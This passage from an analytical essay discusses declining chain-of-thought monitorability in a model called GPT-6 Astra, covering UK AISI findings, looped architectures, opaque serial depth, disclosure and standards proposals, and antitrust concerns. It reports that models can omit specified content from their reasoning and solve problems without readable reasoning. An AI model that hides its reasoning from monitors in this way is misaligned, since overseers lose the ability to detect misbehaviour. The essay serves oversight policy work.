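The December figures come from an account of the UK AISI report by the Chinese news site ifeng. All of the estimates are rough. UK AISI warned that its September estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the outer limits at eight minutes and one hour, because Astra solved nearly everything in the paper's test set. Even the lowest of these figures is higher than what UK AISI measured in earlier models.

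The jump also came years earlier than forecast. *Think Fast*, an earlier paper from the same group, used data up to April 2026 to predict that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Gradual improvement in pretraining would not obviously produce such a break from the trend. Astra also improved most clearly on tasks that need many dependent steps, such as following a chain of references from one entry to the next, and extra depth should help most with those tasks. This makes a contribution from architecture more likely but doesn't prove it, because better training could have taught the model to use its existing depth more efficiently.

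In the UK AISI report, Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The report gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

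Developers can also damage readability by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded the chains of thought of some earlier models during reinforcement learning, against its own policy. After investigating, it concluded that the mistake had probably not done much harm. Redwood Research judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. A company can breach a sound policy through an error in a large training system, which is a reason to check the training as well as the policy.

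### Reporting what the model can do unseen

The proposals to preserve readable reasoning are mostly requests for information. OpenAI had already done much of what the position paper recommended, since it tested monitorability, published the results and let UK AISI add its own. The report did not stop the release, but it gave critics evidence where they would otherwise have had to guess.

Publishing opaque serial depth, as Redwood Research proposes, would fill the most obvious gap. For a looped model, this is roughly the number of layers multiplied by the number of passes. With a verified figure, everyone could have seen in September how far Astra differed from GPT-4, and the same measure would apply to looped and ordinary models. It should be based on the largest number of passes the model can usefully run, because a developer could otherwise report two passes and later switch to eight.

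Measuring depth alone would miss the effect of better pretraining, which lets a model do more with the same layers. draganover therefore wants every leading developer to publish how well its models reason without a chain of thought, and how that changes as its base models improve. OpenAI has done so. Together, the two measures would help separate the effects of architecture and training, a question the September dispute left unsettled.

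The common set of indicators that Davies and Bearman propose would also let companies see whether their rivals were keeping their models' reasoning readable. That could have calmed the dispute faster than a post on X. But they could also show that a rival had gained an advantage by giving up readability.

According to The Next Web, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. The report covers the company's evaluations, its safeguards and the findings of outside evaluators, with five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. OpenAI has signed the whole code. The samples will be less useful if the model's reasoning never becomes text, because the AI Office would then see a question and an answer with little in between. A duty to report also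 doesn't require a company to keep monitorability above any particular level.

### Standards and antitrust

Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, and stressed that this needed careful technical specifications as well as political will. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would be an obvious place to agree on norms. Its members could adopt them quickly, but compliance would be voluntary and the norms would not bind non-members.

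UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes another approach, in which the institute would develop good practice with companies. This work could later inform formal standards, though the institute says it does not want to mandate requirements. AISI has an advantage over an industry body because it tests models itself before release and can compare a company's claims with its own measurements.

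A standard limiting hidden depth would do more than one requiring disclosure, but it would carry a legal risk. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several leading companies agreed not to use more than two loops, a customer could argue that the agreement kept better or cheaper products off the market. A safety purpose may not protect the companies. The US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers in 1978, rejecting its argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public.

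The case concerned prices, and a court might view a technical safety standard more favourably. Still, the doubt gives companies a reason to prefer disclosure, because each then decides alone how to respond to what the others publish. A limit set by law would avoid most of the problem, since companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with their rivals. Pachocki (2026) also favours action beyond the companies, and called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*, published three days after the launch.

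The extra training stage proposed by Bakker and Anwar might make a model's reasoning more informative, which reporting can't do. They tested it on undamaged models and on models whose reasoning they had degraded. In the undamaged models, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer. The training encourages a model to write more of what matters, but it doesn't remove the ability to solve a problem silently, which a model as capable as Astra could still use when it had an incentive to.

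### Competition or ordinary progress

OpenAI released a better model while admitting that it was harder to monitor, as the argument about competition predicts. The argument's other two predictions, that buyers will reward the company and that rivals will follow, are harder to test.

Raschka thought Astra was probably the best model he had used, which suggests that customers had reason to choose it. But OpenAI has hidden most of its models' raw reasoning from users since its first reasoning model. Customers therefore could not see how much readability overseers had lost, so their purchases do not show that they would choose capability over readability. Fear that rivals will train models on the reasoning gives a company reason to hide it from customers, but not from its own monitors.

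Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) came out eleven weeks after Astra and describes a looped model that runs its middle layers three times per token, which the company presents as a way to reach answers in fewer tokens. Looped models were already spreading before anyone outside OpenAI knew about Astra. The basic idea dates from 2018, and Nanbeige had released its looped model in July. The Inkling release therefore isn't clear evidence of the race that the critics predicted, although it looks like one. Thinking Machines also followed the position paper's advice to report on monitorability, devoting a long part of its announcement to the monitorability of looped transformers.

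Competition probably explains some of the causes of the decrease better than others, because OpenAI could have avoided some of them much more cheaply.

| Possible cause | What OpenAI would have had to give up to avoid it |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining | One of the main sources of the model's ability |
| Looping, if Astra uses it | Perhaps 7% to 22% more training compute |
| Shorter reasoning | Speed, and more computing for each answer |
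| Reinforcement learning that raises controllability | Unknown, because OpenAI is still looking for the cause |

Better pretraining is ordinary technical progress that every developer wants, and it would have made models harder to monitor even if OpenAI had had no competitors. Calling this the loss of a restriction is misleading, because a developer could have kept the restriction only by building a weaker model.

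The length of the reasoning is more clearly a choice. In OpenAI's tests, Astra regained much of the lost monitorability when it reasoned for longer. A company could therefore recover some of it by making the model reason for longer by default, with the extra computing as the monitorability tax. At the medium setting, though, Astra reasons much more briefly than Sol. Competition gives a developer a reason to keep reasoning short, because customers value quick, cheap answers. But a monopolist would also want to save computing, and OpenAI has not said why it chose these settings.

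Looping falls in between. *SMELT* estimates a real but modest saving, in the same range as the 20% of extra computing that OpenAI accepts for monitoring its riskiest work. Because OpenAI accepts that much extra computing, it has not simply abandoned oversight under pressure. The Next Web mentions reports that OpenAI deliberately limited visibility to improve the model's capabilities. These would be direct evidence that it traded oversight for capability, but OpenAI has not confirmed them.

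OpenAI's next decisions may be more informative. OpenAI warns in the system card that if later models lose monitorability at a similar rate, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The company promises not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but at the time it did not say where the limit was. If a finished model crosses that limit, OpenAI will have to hold it back, find those new ways or break the promise, all while its rivals keep releasing models.
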